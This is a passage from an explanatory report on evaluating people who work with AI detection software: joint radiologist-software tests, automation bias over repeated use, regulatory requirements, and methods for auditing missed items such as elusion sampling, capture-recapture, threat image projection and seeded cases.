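1. List the critical items, meaning every finding that a radiologist must not miss on these scans. Include findings the software does not look for, such as a tumour.
2. Run the software on old scans with known answers, without showing anybody the output. Sort the scans into those where it is right, middling (a faint or badly placed mark, for example) and wrong.
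3. Choose the displays to compare. The hospital needs at least the plain scans and the display it plans to use. A third version, with the same marks shown after a first look, would help to separate the effect of the marks from the effect of their timing.
4. Assign radiologists and scans so that no display gets better readers or easier scans.
5. Record what the radiologists report, how long they take, and what they look at or open.
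6. Report the results separately for each group of scans.

The correct answer for each scan should come from later scans, surgery or an expert panel. If it comes from the original report, a scan with a bleed that the first radiologist missed will count as harmless. The hospital should also sort the scans into groups before it sees any radiologist's results. Otherwise, it could move awkward cases from one group to another.

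The software's real errors are better test material than invented ones, because its false marks tend to fall on things that look like bleeds, while a box placed at random may be easy to reject. If the software has a cut-off, the test should also count every critical item below it as a miss unless the operator asks for the item and finds it. If the test scored operators only on what they were shown, hiding difficult cases would raise the score.

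### What an average leaves out

Suppose the software is right on 95% of critical scans and wrong on 5%, and the test produces these detection rates:

| Critical scans | Share in real use | Found without software | Found with software | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software right | 95% | 80% | 90% | +10 points |
| Software wrong | 5% | 80% | 20% | −60 points |
| All | 100% | 80% | 86.5% | +6.5 points |

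The last row comes from 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 60 = 6.5. Out of 1,000 patients with critical scans, radiologists find 95 more in the first group and 30 fewer in the second.

The hospital may well decide to buy this software, since 65 more patients get the right diagnosis, but it needs the separate rows to decide properly. If the 30 patients have a kind of bleed that is more than about three times as harmful to miss as the others, the software does more harm than good. The rows also show that the benefit disappears once the software is wrong on one critical scan in seven, which might happen after the hospital buys a new scanner. The supplier can use the rows to decide what to work on, because a display that reduced the 60-point loss to 30 would add another 1.5 points to the average without any change to the model.

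The average result of a test also depends on which cases the testers chose. If the software were right in half the cases and wrong in the other half, the same radiologists using the same software would show a loss of 25 points. Testers therefore have to weight each group by its estimated share of cases in real use when they calculate an overall figure.

### How many readings the test needs

The most important test cases are critical scans that the software gets wrong, and these are usually the smallest group. If a hospital draws 100 critical scans at random from its archive, the software will be wrong on only about five, so the hospital has to look for those cases deliberately.

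Suppose it wants to know whether radiologists find 80% of these bleeds without the software but only 60% with it. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of independent readings for each display:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 82

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it does exist, which statisticians call 80% power. The 0.7 is the average of the two detection rates. Smaller differences need far more data, and distinguishing an 80% detection rate from a 70% rate takes nearly 300 readings per display.

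Readings by the same radiologist are seldom independent, because a careful radiologist tends to be careful on every scan. If each radiologist uses only one display, testers can account for this similarity by multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of readings per person and r measures how similar one person's results are. With ten readings each and an r of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the test needs about 156 readings, or 16 radiologists, per display.

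The number of scans can also limit what a test shows. Sixteen radiologists who all read the same five scans produce 80 readings, but these mostly show how people respond to those five scans. If one scan has an unusually obvious bleed, every reader will find it.

### Crossed studies, washout and counterbalancing

Radiology researchers deal with these differences by having many readers judge many cases. In a fully crossed study, every reader judges every case with every display. Twelve radiologists who read 100 scans both with and without marks would produce 2,400 readings. Each radiologist is compared with herself and each scan with itself, so differences in skill and scan difficulty largely cancel out. Health authorities often expect this design because readers vary so much, according to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US rules from a professional society for regulatory staff.

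The drawback is that every reader sees each scan twice. Researchers usually leave a washout period of several weeks between the two readings so that readers forget the images, though a radiologist may remember a striking tumour for years. They also counterbalance the order, so that half the readers start with the software and half without it. The Singapore study of chest X-rays skipped this step, so practice may explain some of its results.

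Testers can avoid having radiologists read the same scan twice by splitting the scans. Half the radiologists read scans 1 to 50 with marks and 51 to 100 without, and the other half do the reverse. This design needs about twice as many radiologists for the same number of readings.

When the software makes errors also matters, because people who see an early mistake may distrust everything that follows. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) controlled for this in experiments on judging the fat content of meals. They shuffled the pictures, but the simulated AI always made its six errors at questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23, so every participant had the same early experience of the AI. The results might differ if the first error came at question 20. A hospital could test this by comparing an early-error group with a late-error group.

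### Rare targets and unexpected ones

A test at realistic prevalence is often impractical. In the hospital's queue, 1 scan in 100 is critical, and the software is wrong on 1 in 20 of those. To collect 82 readings of critical scans that the software got wrong, radiologists would have to read 164,000 scans with each display, which is more than two years of the hospital's work. Testers therefore use an enriched set. If half of the scans are critical and the software is wrong on a quarter of those, 656 readings with each display are enough.

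Enrichment changes how people search, though. Because of the low-prevalence effect, radiologists who see a bleed on every second scan will miss a smaller share of them than they would on a normal day. An enriched test can therefore make a dangerous display look safe, as it would have in the mammogram experiments with marks. One compromise is to compare several displays with an enriched set, then test the best one in longer sessions with few critical scans.

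An enriched set also contains too many of the software's errors. A radiologist who sees the software fail on one bleed in four will soon learn to check it, but she might never learn to if it failed on one in 20. To keep the failure rate realistic, the testers could give each radiologist 100 critical scans, including five that the software gets wrong. They would then need at least 17 radiologists per display to collect 82 readings of those errors, plus enough harmless scans to keep bleeds from becoming routine.

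It is even harder to test whether operators notice items outside the software's task. A radiologist checking scans for bleeds will be surprised by a tumour only once, because after that she will look for tumours. If each person can be tested on only one such item, 82 readings require 82 people for each display. Testers can get slightly more readings from each person by hiding different surprises, such as a tumour in one scan and a fracture in another, but the first may put people on guard for the rest. A supplier that sells to 50 hospitals could run such a test, but few hospitals could do so alone.

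### Measuring decisions instead of trust

Designers can pick the worse display if they rely on a quick questionnaire that asks radiologists whether they trust the software and like its display. Buçinca and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for an AI's advice on meals. One showed similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. When participants made real decisions, they noticed the AI's errors more often with the similar plates, but they trusted and preferred the list of ingredients.

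A separate group had to predict what the AI would decide, a common shortcut in such research. These participants trusted and preferred the explanations that showed similar plates, while people who made their own decisions said the opposite. Predicting the AI's answer forces people to study its explanation, which they may ignore when they are judging the meal themselves. Buçinca and colleagues also warn that asking people to think aloud can make them work harder than they otherwise would. The task was low-stakes, but these findings are a good reason to judge a display by what radiologists find and miss.

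The basic measures are the hit and false alarm rates for each group of scans, which testers can use to calculate sensitivity and criterion. The time an operator takes to recover after the software misleads her is also useful to record, since a nurse who corrects a mistake within two minutes may do no harm.

### Gaze

Decisions show that a radiologist missed a bleed but not why. An eye tracker records where she looks on the screen, and researchers usually calculate three things from the recording:

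| Measure | How testers calculate it | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first fixation | Time from the image's appearance until the eyes first settle on the critical item | The display led her to it sooner or later |
| Dwell time | Total time the eyes spend on the item | She examined it more or less closely |
| Coverage | Share of the image within a set distance of any fixation | She searched more or less of the image |

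Eye tracking can help testers distinguish items that operators never looked at from items they looked at and dismissed. Suppose radiologists read 100 scans, each with a small tumour that the software does not mark. Without the software, they miss 20 tumours, including 8 they never looked at. When the software marks a bleed elsewhere on the same scans, they miss 35, including 22 they never looked at. Tumours that nobody looked at therefore account for 14 of the 15 extra misses. The marks seem to have drawn attention away from the tumours, so the hospital might ask radiologists to search the rest of the image in a fixed order. If radiologists had looked at most of the extra tumours they missed, the absence of a mark might have reassured them, and a better search routine would not help much.

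Eye-tracking recordings can mislead researchers about what a radiologist noticed. She may see an obvious tumour from the corner of her eye and wrongly decide it is harmless, in which case the recording shows no fixation on it. She can also rest her eyes on the tumour while thinking about a bleed. In a stack of CT slices, her eyes may pass over the right spot while a different slice is on the screen. The tracker itself can also be inaccurate. At a distance of 60 centimetres, an error of one degree moves the recorded gaze by about a centimetre, which is enough to confuse a tumour with a mark beside it.

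Coverage depends on the distance the researcher chooses, and increasing it from 2.5 to 3.5 degrees nearly doubles the area each fixation covers. Coverage is therefore useful for comparing two displays in the same study, but not for saying that a radiologist searched 60% of the brain.

Lower coverage or a shorter dwell time isn't necessarily worse, because an expert may need only a glance, so testers should interpret both measures alongside detection. For lists and queues, a log of which items the operator opened is cheaper than eye tracking and often good enough.

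### Questions during a paused simulation

A commander or control-room operator has to follow a changing situation, so researchers learn little about what he has noticed from a single answer per case. They can instead run a simulation, pause it at an unannounced moment, blank the screens and ask questions. In a convoy exercise, they might ask where each drone is, which threat is closest to the convoy, and whether the convoy will reach the bridge before the enemy does. The questions test what the commander has noticed, whether he understands it and what he expects next, and researchers can check his answers against the simulation.

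These questions can reveal attentional tunnelling that the final score does not show. Suppose commanders with a new display correctly answer 90% of questions about highlighted vehicles, up from 70%, but only 40% of questions about the rest of the map, down from 60%. If nothing important happens elsewhere on the map during the exercise, their final scores will improve, but their answers show that they would probably have been slow to notice an important event there.

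Pausing an exercise to question operators interrupts the task and shows them what to watch. A commander who is asked about civilians on the road during the first pause will watch the road from then on. To limit this effect, researchers can vary the questions and ask about important but unexpected things late in the exercise. Recall is also an imperfect measure of awareness, because a control-room operator who can't remember a pressure reading may know exactly where to find it. Asking her while the screens stay on, and timing her answer, would account for this, although the question may prompt her to check information she had neglected.

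### Results that change with repeated use

Most of these tests last a day or less, but a radiologist may use the same software for years. In July 2026, Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, set out four effects that a longer trial can measure. Suppose that two months into a trial, the hospital's radiologists find these shares of bleeds:

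| Experience with the software | Bleeds found |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Have it today for the first time | 90% |
| Have had it since the start | 84% |
| Had it from the start, but not today | 77% |

The immediate effect is the 10-point gain on first use. The habituation effect is the difference between long-term and first-time users, a loss of 6 points. Together they give the global effect, the 4-point gain the hospital has by month two. The skilling effect is the difference between radiologists who lose the software and those who never had it, a loss of 3 points. A one-session test would measure only the 10-point gain.

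The gain might shrink because radiologists follow the software too readily or because they have started to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. Sorting cases by whether the software is right, as in a joint test, would also help. Growing over-reliance should lead to more misses where the software is wrong, while growing neglect should reduce the gains where it is right. The gain might instead grow over time if radiologists need a few weeks to learn what the software is good at. A hospital could then let them practice on old scans before they use the software on patients.

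To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which people start and stop using the software at different times. With three periods, it needs six groups:

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Software | Software | Software |
| Never | None | None | None |
| Start in period 2 | None | Software | Software |
| Start in period 3 | None | None | Software |
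| Stop in period 2 | Software | None | None |
| Stop in period 3 | Software | Software | None |

In period 3, the immediate effect is the difference between radiologists who have just started using the software and those who never had it. The skilling effect is the difference between those who have just stopped using it and those who never had it. Radiologists who share an office may influence one another, so assigning whole departments to each group could be safer.

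A simpler trial would switch the software on or off at random for each scan. But each radiologist would then use it only about half as much as normal. If radiologists follow the software more as they get used to it, the trial would measure their behavior before that habit had fully developed. Wang and Baiocchi derive the size of this error for a model of growing automation bias. If the software is right 90% of the time and full exposure raises radiologists' agreement with it by 20 percentage points, a fairly strong effect, a long trial would understate the software's effect on accuracy by 8 percentage points.

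The trial understates the benefit even though people are becoming over-reliant, because in this model they become more likely to agree with the software whether it is right or wrong, and it is usually right. If agreement rises from 70% to 90%, overall accuracy rises from 66% to 82%, but accuracy on the cases where the software is wrong falls from 30% to 10%. A long trial that reported only the average would therefore make increasing automation bias look like an improvement.

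In the same model, the proposed staggered design needed about 175 decision-makers to estimate the average global effect more accurately than the simpler design when past use had a strong influence, and about 3,700 when it had a weak one. Few hospitals have 175 radiologists. But the simpler design can't measure the other three effects without further assumptions, so a large hospital network that worries about lost skill might still choose the staggered one.

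Researchers have seldom tested whether the effects of algorithmic advice change with use or last afterwards. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of such advice published between January 2023 and June 2026. All had people use the algorithm more than once, but only 51 (18.6%) examined either question. Three-quarters of the 274 took place in a laboratory or used written cases, and the median number of decisions per person was 28, less than a morning's work for many radiologists. The counts are approximate because an AI tool did the searching and screening and one researcher checked the extracted data.

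### The argument for making joint tests standard

Since 2020, Morey, Rayo and Woods, who ran the nursing study, have been developing a method they call Joint Activity Testing. In an article for AI Frontiers, they propose three rules. First, organisations should test AI together with the people who will use it. Second, they should cover a range of challenging cases on which the AI does well, struggles and fails, and consider each separately. Third, they should not expect to make a system safe by patching each failure a test reveals, because every test misses some weaknesses and a patch can introduce new ones. The researchers want tests to focus on whether people can recognise an unexpected failure and recover from it. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) presents the first two rules as minimum requirements for safety-critical work.

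The first rule is based partly on their claim that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will benefit from it or recover from its mistakes. If so, a hospital can't protect itself by giving the software only to senior staff, or predict the result from the software's accuracy. The mammogram study mostly supports this claim, since even very experienced radiologists became much less accurate when given deliberately wrong suggestions.

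The third rule needs some qualification, because Morey, Rayo and Woods object to relying on patches alone. If a test shows that the software never marks bleeds near the base of the skull, the supplier should still try to fix that. The hospital would then have to test again, because radiologists may trust the improved software more and search less.

The researchers concede that joint tests are slower, more expensive and harder to plan than automated software tests. Most of their laboratory's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants, according to Ohio State University. The nursing study had 462 because students took part through a course. By the calculation above, a test of 30 people who each meet one unexpected item could detect only a very large difference between two displays. The team is writing software to prepare test cases faster, and a guide to simple analyses, so that companies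 can test early prototypes while changes are still cheap.

Morey, Rayo and Woods call joint testing the only reliable way at present to predict how people and AI will perform together, but their article doesn't support a claim that strong because it doesn't compare test results with what happened after deployment. They report that every technology they tested had significant vulnerabilities. This could mean that such weaknesses are common, or that challenging cases will expose a weakness in almost any system. The argument for some kind of joint test doesn't depend on it being the only reliable method, because testing software alone can't measure its effect on people.

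### What regulators require

The same article argues that both the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST and Article 14 of the EU AI Act call for human oversight but do not examine how AI changes people's decisions.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including through suitable interface tools. Developers must also supply each system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as far as appropriate, "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on it too much. The article names automation bias, and so recognises that AI can change people's decisions, but it doesn't require tests with operators or set a level of performance that operators must reach.

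A supplier might therefore try to meet the awareness duty with a paragraph in the manual. That would probably achieve little, because training and warnings have worked poorly against automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the law's focus on AI providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and predicts that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce. A regulator could still argue that showing "effective" oversight requires testing people, but Article 14 does not settle the question.

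Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which the National Law Review says include medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore buy triage software in 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 ever applying to it.

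American rules go much further for software that marks possible abnormalities on certain radiology images. Suppliers must show that the software improves readers' performance, as FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) explains. This guidance is not binding, but the regulation behind it is. Testing the software without readers is not enough, so the criticism of Article 14 does not apply to these products.

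FDA also recognises that results can depend on when the marks appear, their size, shape and number, and what the reader knows about the abnormalities the software looks for. A supplier that changes any of these may therefore need new evidence, even if the model stays the same. In its guidance, FDA accepts studies outside the clinic and notes that a trial in routine care may be impractical for very rare diseases.

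The requirement has gaps, though. An average gain of 6.5 points would count as an improvement in readers' performance, regardless of how they did on the scans where the software was wrong. Suppliers must include enough cases from important groups to estimate performance in each, but FDA's examples are groups defined by other diseases or by how the image was taken, not by the software's errors. The guidance also excludes triage software, which falls under the separate rule on effective triage.

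FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes appendices on validating performance and evaluating usability. Henry and Forton (2026), in *FDA's human factors expectations*, describe its advice on designing and testing the interface as fairly extensive. A usability test usually checks whether people can operate a device and understand its output. A radiologist could pass by reading every mark correctly and still miss a tumour the system didn't mark, so usability testing can't replace testing the operator and system together.

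The final version is on the B-list, the lower-priority part of FDA's plan for new guidance. In August, FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI before they go on sale. Written summaries would be a good candidate for joint testing. Testers could deliberately leave information out of some summaries and count how many doctors open the original notes.

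## Finding missed items in a system already in use

A joint test covers only the operators, cases and displays that the testers chose. Afterwards, hospitals buy new scanners, intruders change their methods and operators get used to the software, so somebody has to keep looking for misses. This is difficult because operators don't record items they don't see. The security company that shows its analysts 100 of each day's 10,000 events logs verdicts only on those 100, so its log would be the same whether the other 9,900 included 3 critical events or 300.

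Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that studying the shown events more closely can't solve this. A second company could have the same scores and the same verdicts on its shown events, but with every hidden event critical. A method that uses only those data must give both companies the same upper limit on misses. The only safe limit for the second company is all 9,900, so the first company must get that limit too. Extrapolating from the shown list to get a lower limit requires assuming that critical events keep getting rarer as scores fall, which is false in a blind spot.

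The company therefore needs information from outside the list. It can review a sample of hidden events, compare the software with another detector, insert events with known answers, or trace incidents back to the log.

### Sampling below the cut-off

Lawyers have long had to check for relevant documents that a search missed. In US lawsuits, each side may have to hand over relevant documents from a huge collection, and uses search terms or software to find them. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the remaining documents. The law firm Sidley describes this "null set" as the documents that matched no search term, plus those that reviewers judged irrelevant. In a patent dispute over neck-worn fans, a January 2023 order required one company to run such a test on emails its searches had not matched, according to the decision on FindLaw.

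Suppose the security analysts review 300 of the 9,900 hidden events and find nothing critical. If a share p of the hidden events is critical, the chance of this result is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If a random sample contains no missed events, dividing 3 by the sample size gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the share of items that are missed events. For 300 reviews, that limit is 1%, or 99 events among 9,900 items, although the software actually missed only 3. The calculation is correct, but 300 reviews are too few to tell 3 misses from 99. A sample of that size would contain none of the three missed events 91% of the time.

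Even 1% could mean that the software missed most of the critical events. It showed the analysts 17, so if it hid another 99, it found only 15% of the total. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate the share of relevant documents found, and recommends sampling the reviewed documents too. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes some lawyers' "odd fixation" on a sample of 2,399 documents, which estimates the share of relevant documents in the discarded pile to within 2 percentage points. For the security company, 2 percentage points would be 198 events, about ten times the number of critical events in a day.

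Rare misses demand much larger samples:

| Hidden events reviewed | Critical events found | 95% upper limit on critical events hidden per day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 16 |
| 19,800 | 6 | 6 |

At 15 minutes per review, even 300 reviews would occupy all five analysts for three days. The company could instead review ten hidden events a day and pool the results, but reaching 3,000 reviews would take 300 days, and reaching 19,800 would take more than five years. Pooling also gives only an average for the whole period, which could hide a bad week or mix results from different versions of the model.

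Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, however the company chooses events to review, the number of reviews it needs to rule out a given number of misses grows in proportion to the size of the hidden pool divided by that number. Ruling out 5 misses instead of 10 takes roughly twice as many reviews, even if the company uses the results of earlier reviews to choose each event.

The company can focus on the events that matter most by dividing the hidden pool into groups and sampling each separately (stratified sampling). If 900 events scored just below the cut-off, and analysts review 300 of these and find nothing critical, the upper limit for that group is 7 critical events. But this leaves the other 9,000 hidden events unexamined, and events in a blind spot may well be among them. The company should therefore also group events by type. If 300 of the hidden events are file transfers by employees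 with legitimate access, a random sample of 300 hidden events would include only about nine of them. Analysts could check all 300 transfers instead.

Each group's limit has its own chance of being wrong. To keep the total chance at 5% across five groups, the company can allow 1% for each, which means the shortcut divides 4.6, instead of 3, by the sample size. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they recognise only 90% of the critical events they sample, the limit of 99 rises to about 110.

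### A bank that stopped testing

When misses are common, even a small sample can reveal them. U.S. Bank used software to flag transactions that might involve money laundering, and capped the number of alerts. Starting in 2007, its investigators reviewed samples of transactions that fell just below the limits. By November 2011, staff had concluded that about half of the transactions reviewed over the past year had led to a report of suspicious activity, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency.

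Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. Instead, the bank ended the tests in April 2012 and kept the caps, which allowed it to employ fewer investigators. At the time, it had about 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. A later review, mostly of six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, found that the bank had failed to report over $318 million in suspicious activity because it suppressed alerts. The bank filed 1,528 late reports as a result. FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty for these and other violations.

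The 50% figure covers only transactions just below the limits, so it can't be applied to everything the bank suppressed. But it was more than enough to show that the caps were too low. The bank's test was good, but no rule required the bank to act on the results.

### Comparing the system with an independent detector

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and then counting how many in a second catch are marked. *Use of the capture-recapture technique* (Spoor, Airey and colleagues, 1996) applied the same idea to searches for medical studies.

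Suppose the security company also has a detector that relies on door records and employees' reports instead of network data. On one day the main system finds 17 critical events, the other detector finds 10, and 8 are common to both. The main system therefore caught 8 of the other detector's 10 events. If it catches 80% of all critical events, its 17 imply a total of

17 × 10 ÷ 8 ≈ 21

A version that reduces bias in small samples, which *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses to count infections, also gives 21:

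(17 + 1) × (10 + 1) ÷ (8 + 1) − 1 = 21

The 95% interval is about 17 to 25, but the true total is at least 19 because the two detectors together found 19 different events. The main system missed an estimated four events, two of which the other detector caught. This comparison takes far less work than checking a random sample, because analysts only check events that at least one detector reported. Böhning and Patilea (2008), in *A capture–recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, developed estimates for medical screening in which only people with a positive result have their disease status confirmed.

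The estimate assumes that an event one detector catches is no more likely than any other to be caught by the second. This often fails, even when the detectors share no data, because some events are harder for everyone to find. In this example, each detector finds 80% of obvious events and 10% of subtle ones:

| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical events | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by the main system | 16 | 2 | 18 |
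| Found by the other detector | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Found by both, on average | 12.8 | 0.2 | 13 |

The formula gives 18 × 18 ÷ 13, or about 25 events, when there are 40. Most of the overlap comes from obvious events, which makes both detectors look better than they are. If neither detector could find any of the 20 subtle events, those events would not affect the estimate.

People can also make sources overlap too much, which makes the estimated total too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the hospital doctors who record a diagnosis are often also responsible for reporting it to the other registers, so a case in one source is more likely to be in another. The review strongly recommends using at least three sources so that researchers can check whether two of them overlap too much. A third detector still can't reveal a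 kind of event that all three miss. If employees don't report incidents that the security team has already handled, the overlap shrinks and the estimated total is too high.

A random sample can serve as the second detector, because random selection doesn't favour obvious events. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) proposes this for disease surveillance, where people who volunteer for tests are not representative. Researchers add a small random sample after voluntary testing closes, so that it doesn't affect who volunteers. According to *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), combining the sample with the known cases can estimate the total much more precisely than the classical formula. For the security company, though, each critical event in a daily sample of 300 would represent 33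 hidden ones. The estimated total would be 17 on most days and 50 on others, so the company would still have to pool data from many days.

### Inserted threats in airport screening

Airports use threat image projection (TIP) to measure how well screeners do with the items on their screens. TIP inserts pictures of weapons and bombs into the X-ray images that screeners check during normal work. Neither sampling nor a second detector measures this.

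Threat image projection software either adds a recorded image of a threat to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag or shows a complete recorded image of a bag with a threat inside. The second version works only where screeners can't see the actual bags. The January 2023 text of the EU rules requires the software to spread threats evenly across images and give no hint that one is coming (European Commission, 2023). Where airports use complete images, a screener should not normally see the same one again within 12 months. Britain kept nearly the same requirements in its version of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015).

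When a screener suspects a threat, she presses a button, and the software displays a message showing whether it had inserted one. A message also appears if she misses an inserted threat. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports that this happens after a set time. Under the EU rules, the message must not cover the bag, and for hits and misses it must appear with the inserted image. Each screener logs in with a personal identifier, and the system must be able to store individual results for at least 12 months.

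Screeners are usually scored on their hit rate for inserted threats. The hit rate can't separate sensitivity from criterion (how readily a screener reports a threat), since someone who pressed the button for every bag would score 100%. False alarms are hard to count because screeners also reject bags for other reasons, such as large bottles of liquid.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed almost 1.2 million inserted threats that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. As long as average hit rates stayed below 90%, about 100 inserted threats per screener were enough for roughly 70% of the variation in screeners' scores to reflect real differences rather than luck. That is adequate for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80%, and ideally more than 90%, before a score has consequences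 for an individual. Reaching 90% took between 357 and 728 inserted threats per screener, but the average screener saw only 345 in six months.

The number needed grew because hit rates rose and screeners' scores became more alike. Screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored images. Airports can reduce this recognition by replacing images that nearly everyone finds.

Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners found 79% of these items. An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's TIP hit rate was associated with almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, so the scores give some indication of how well a screener finds real threats. But hit rates were higher for inserted threats than for the real items, so an airport should not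 assume that a screener with a score of 90% would find 90% of real bombs.

Unrealistic images explain only a little of this gap. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 professional screeners search images from an airport's TIP system. Threats were easier to find when they lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag, but removing this flaw would have raised the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Detection fell far more, by about 10 percentage points, when the researchers left out simple bags, and a real attacker would probably choose a cluttered one.

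Inserting threats also changes the task being measured. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, 2.9% of images contained an inserted threat. This makes threats far more common than they would otherwise be and may counteract the low-prevalence effect, so the hit rate describes screeners who expect a threat several times an hour. Buser and colleagues warn that these screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe after seeing the message that it contained no inserted threat. They consider covert tests necessary for this reason, and because TIP doesn't test bag searches or pat-downs.

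### Seeded cases in other kinds of work

TIP is a form of seeding, a method that a hospital or security company could also use. A security company could test its analysts by putting an imitation intrusion straight into the list of 100. Adding the intrusion to the raw data before the model scores anything would test the model too, and the company could then check the log to see whether the software hid the event, nobody opened it, or an analyst dismissed it. Placing the same seeded event at different ranks, as in the swap experiments, would also show how much position matters.

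Seeded cases can test only for dangers that somebody thought to include. They also have to be new to the model, because a scan from its training data may get an unusually accurate score. If the company's own engineers invent an intrusion, it may resemble the attacks they built the software to catch, so copying recent attacks on other companies would be better.

A seeded scan in a hospital could cause harm if a doctor acted on it. The safest approach is to use an old scan under a fictional name, tell the radiologist it was seeded as soon as she submits her report, and keep the report from reaching a ward or a patient's record. The hospital should never alter a real patient's scan. Airports that insert threats into scans of real bags require the screener, after finding an inserted threat, to check the bag again without it. Even a harmless seeded scan takes time from real patients, so a hospital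 might stop seeding when the queue is long. An army should use seeded targets only in exercises and recorded data, because a false missile launcher on a live map could lead to a real strike.

Staff should know that seeded cases exist, but not when to expect them. The screeners in the Buser study knew that TIP monitored their performance. Managers also need to be careful when judging individuals on a small number of seeded cases. A radiologist who finds 90% of bleeds has a 26% chance of missing at least two out of ten seeded ones, so a policy of punishing two misses would often punish good radiologists. If the hospital seeded 2% of its 200 daily scans, it would add four critical scans a day to the two real ones. With ten radiologists, collecting 100 results for each would take 250 working days. Pooled results for the whole department would be useful much sooner.

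### Later outcomes and logs

Some missed items become known without anyone looking for them, as when a woman is diagnosed with cancer between screenings or stolen customer records appear for sale. If the organisation kept the necessary logs, investigators can check whether the software showed the item, where it appeared, and whether anyone opened it.

Suppose a screening programme learns in one year of 40 cancers diagnosed in women whose mammograms had been read as clear. Radiologists reread those mammograms, mixed with those of women who stayed healthy, so that knowing the outcome doesn't influence what they see. If they find no sign of cancer in 25 of the 40, those cancers probably weren't visible at the time. For the other 15, the programme can check the log for the software's scores and marks. If the software gave 12 of them low scores, the programme should look at the model. If it marked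 12 of them and the radiologists dismissed the marks, the display or the number of false marks is a more likely cause.

Of the four methods, only this one can uncover a danger that no detector, reviewer or test designer recognised. But the answers may take years to arrive, and some never arrive.

Logs of working time give a much earlier warning. If the median time for low-scored scans falls from 60 seconds to 15 in the months after a hospital installs software, someone should check how carefully radiologists are reading them. Time alone can't show this, partly because a scan can stay open while the radiologist answers the phone.

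The number of findings that radiologists add on their own is more informative, provided the hospital knows roughly how many the software misses. This was not known in the Singapore study. At the hospital with 200 scans a day, the unflagged scans contain about ten critical ones every 100 days. If radiologists recognise 80% of those, they should report about eight, and the probability of their reporting only two by chance is less than 2%. A count that low would probably mean that the software has started to miss fewer critical scans or the radiologists have started to miss more. Seeding the unflagged scans with known critical ones would show which, because the hospital would know how many there were to find.

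### Deciding what to change

The security company could combine these methods in a modest plan. Each day, analysts would review five hidden events chosen at random and five from the types that could do the most harm. The company would also add one simulated intrusion a day to the raw data. Every month, it would compare its results with those of the independent detector and check review times and added findings, and it would trace every known incident back to the log.

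If the ten daily reviews replace the last ten events on the analysts' list, the analysts find about one fewer critical event every three days, under the earlier assumptions about how quickly critical events become rarer down the list. Ten random reviews a day would find one only about every 330 days, so the reviews are worthwhile only if the company uses what it learns from them. Even after a year, the five fully random reviews a day could at best show that hidden critical events average no more than about 16 a day, so the company should not rely on them alone.

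U.S. Bank's experience is a reason to agree on the responses before the results arrive, and to send the results to somebody who isn't responsible for the staffing budget. The company might adopt rules like these:

| Result | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden critical events are of many kinds | The list is too short | Show more events and add analysts |
| Hidden critical events are mostly of one kind | The model has a blind spot | Show every event of that kind for now, then change the model |
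| Seeded events appear low on the list and nobody opens them | Position or workload | Change the order, group duplicates or reduce the workload |
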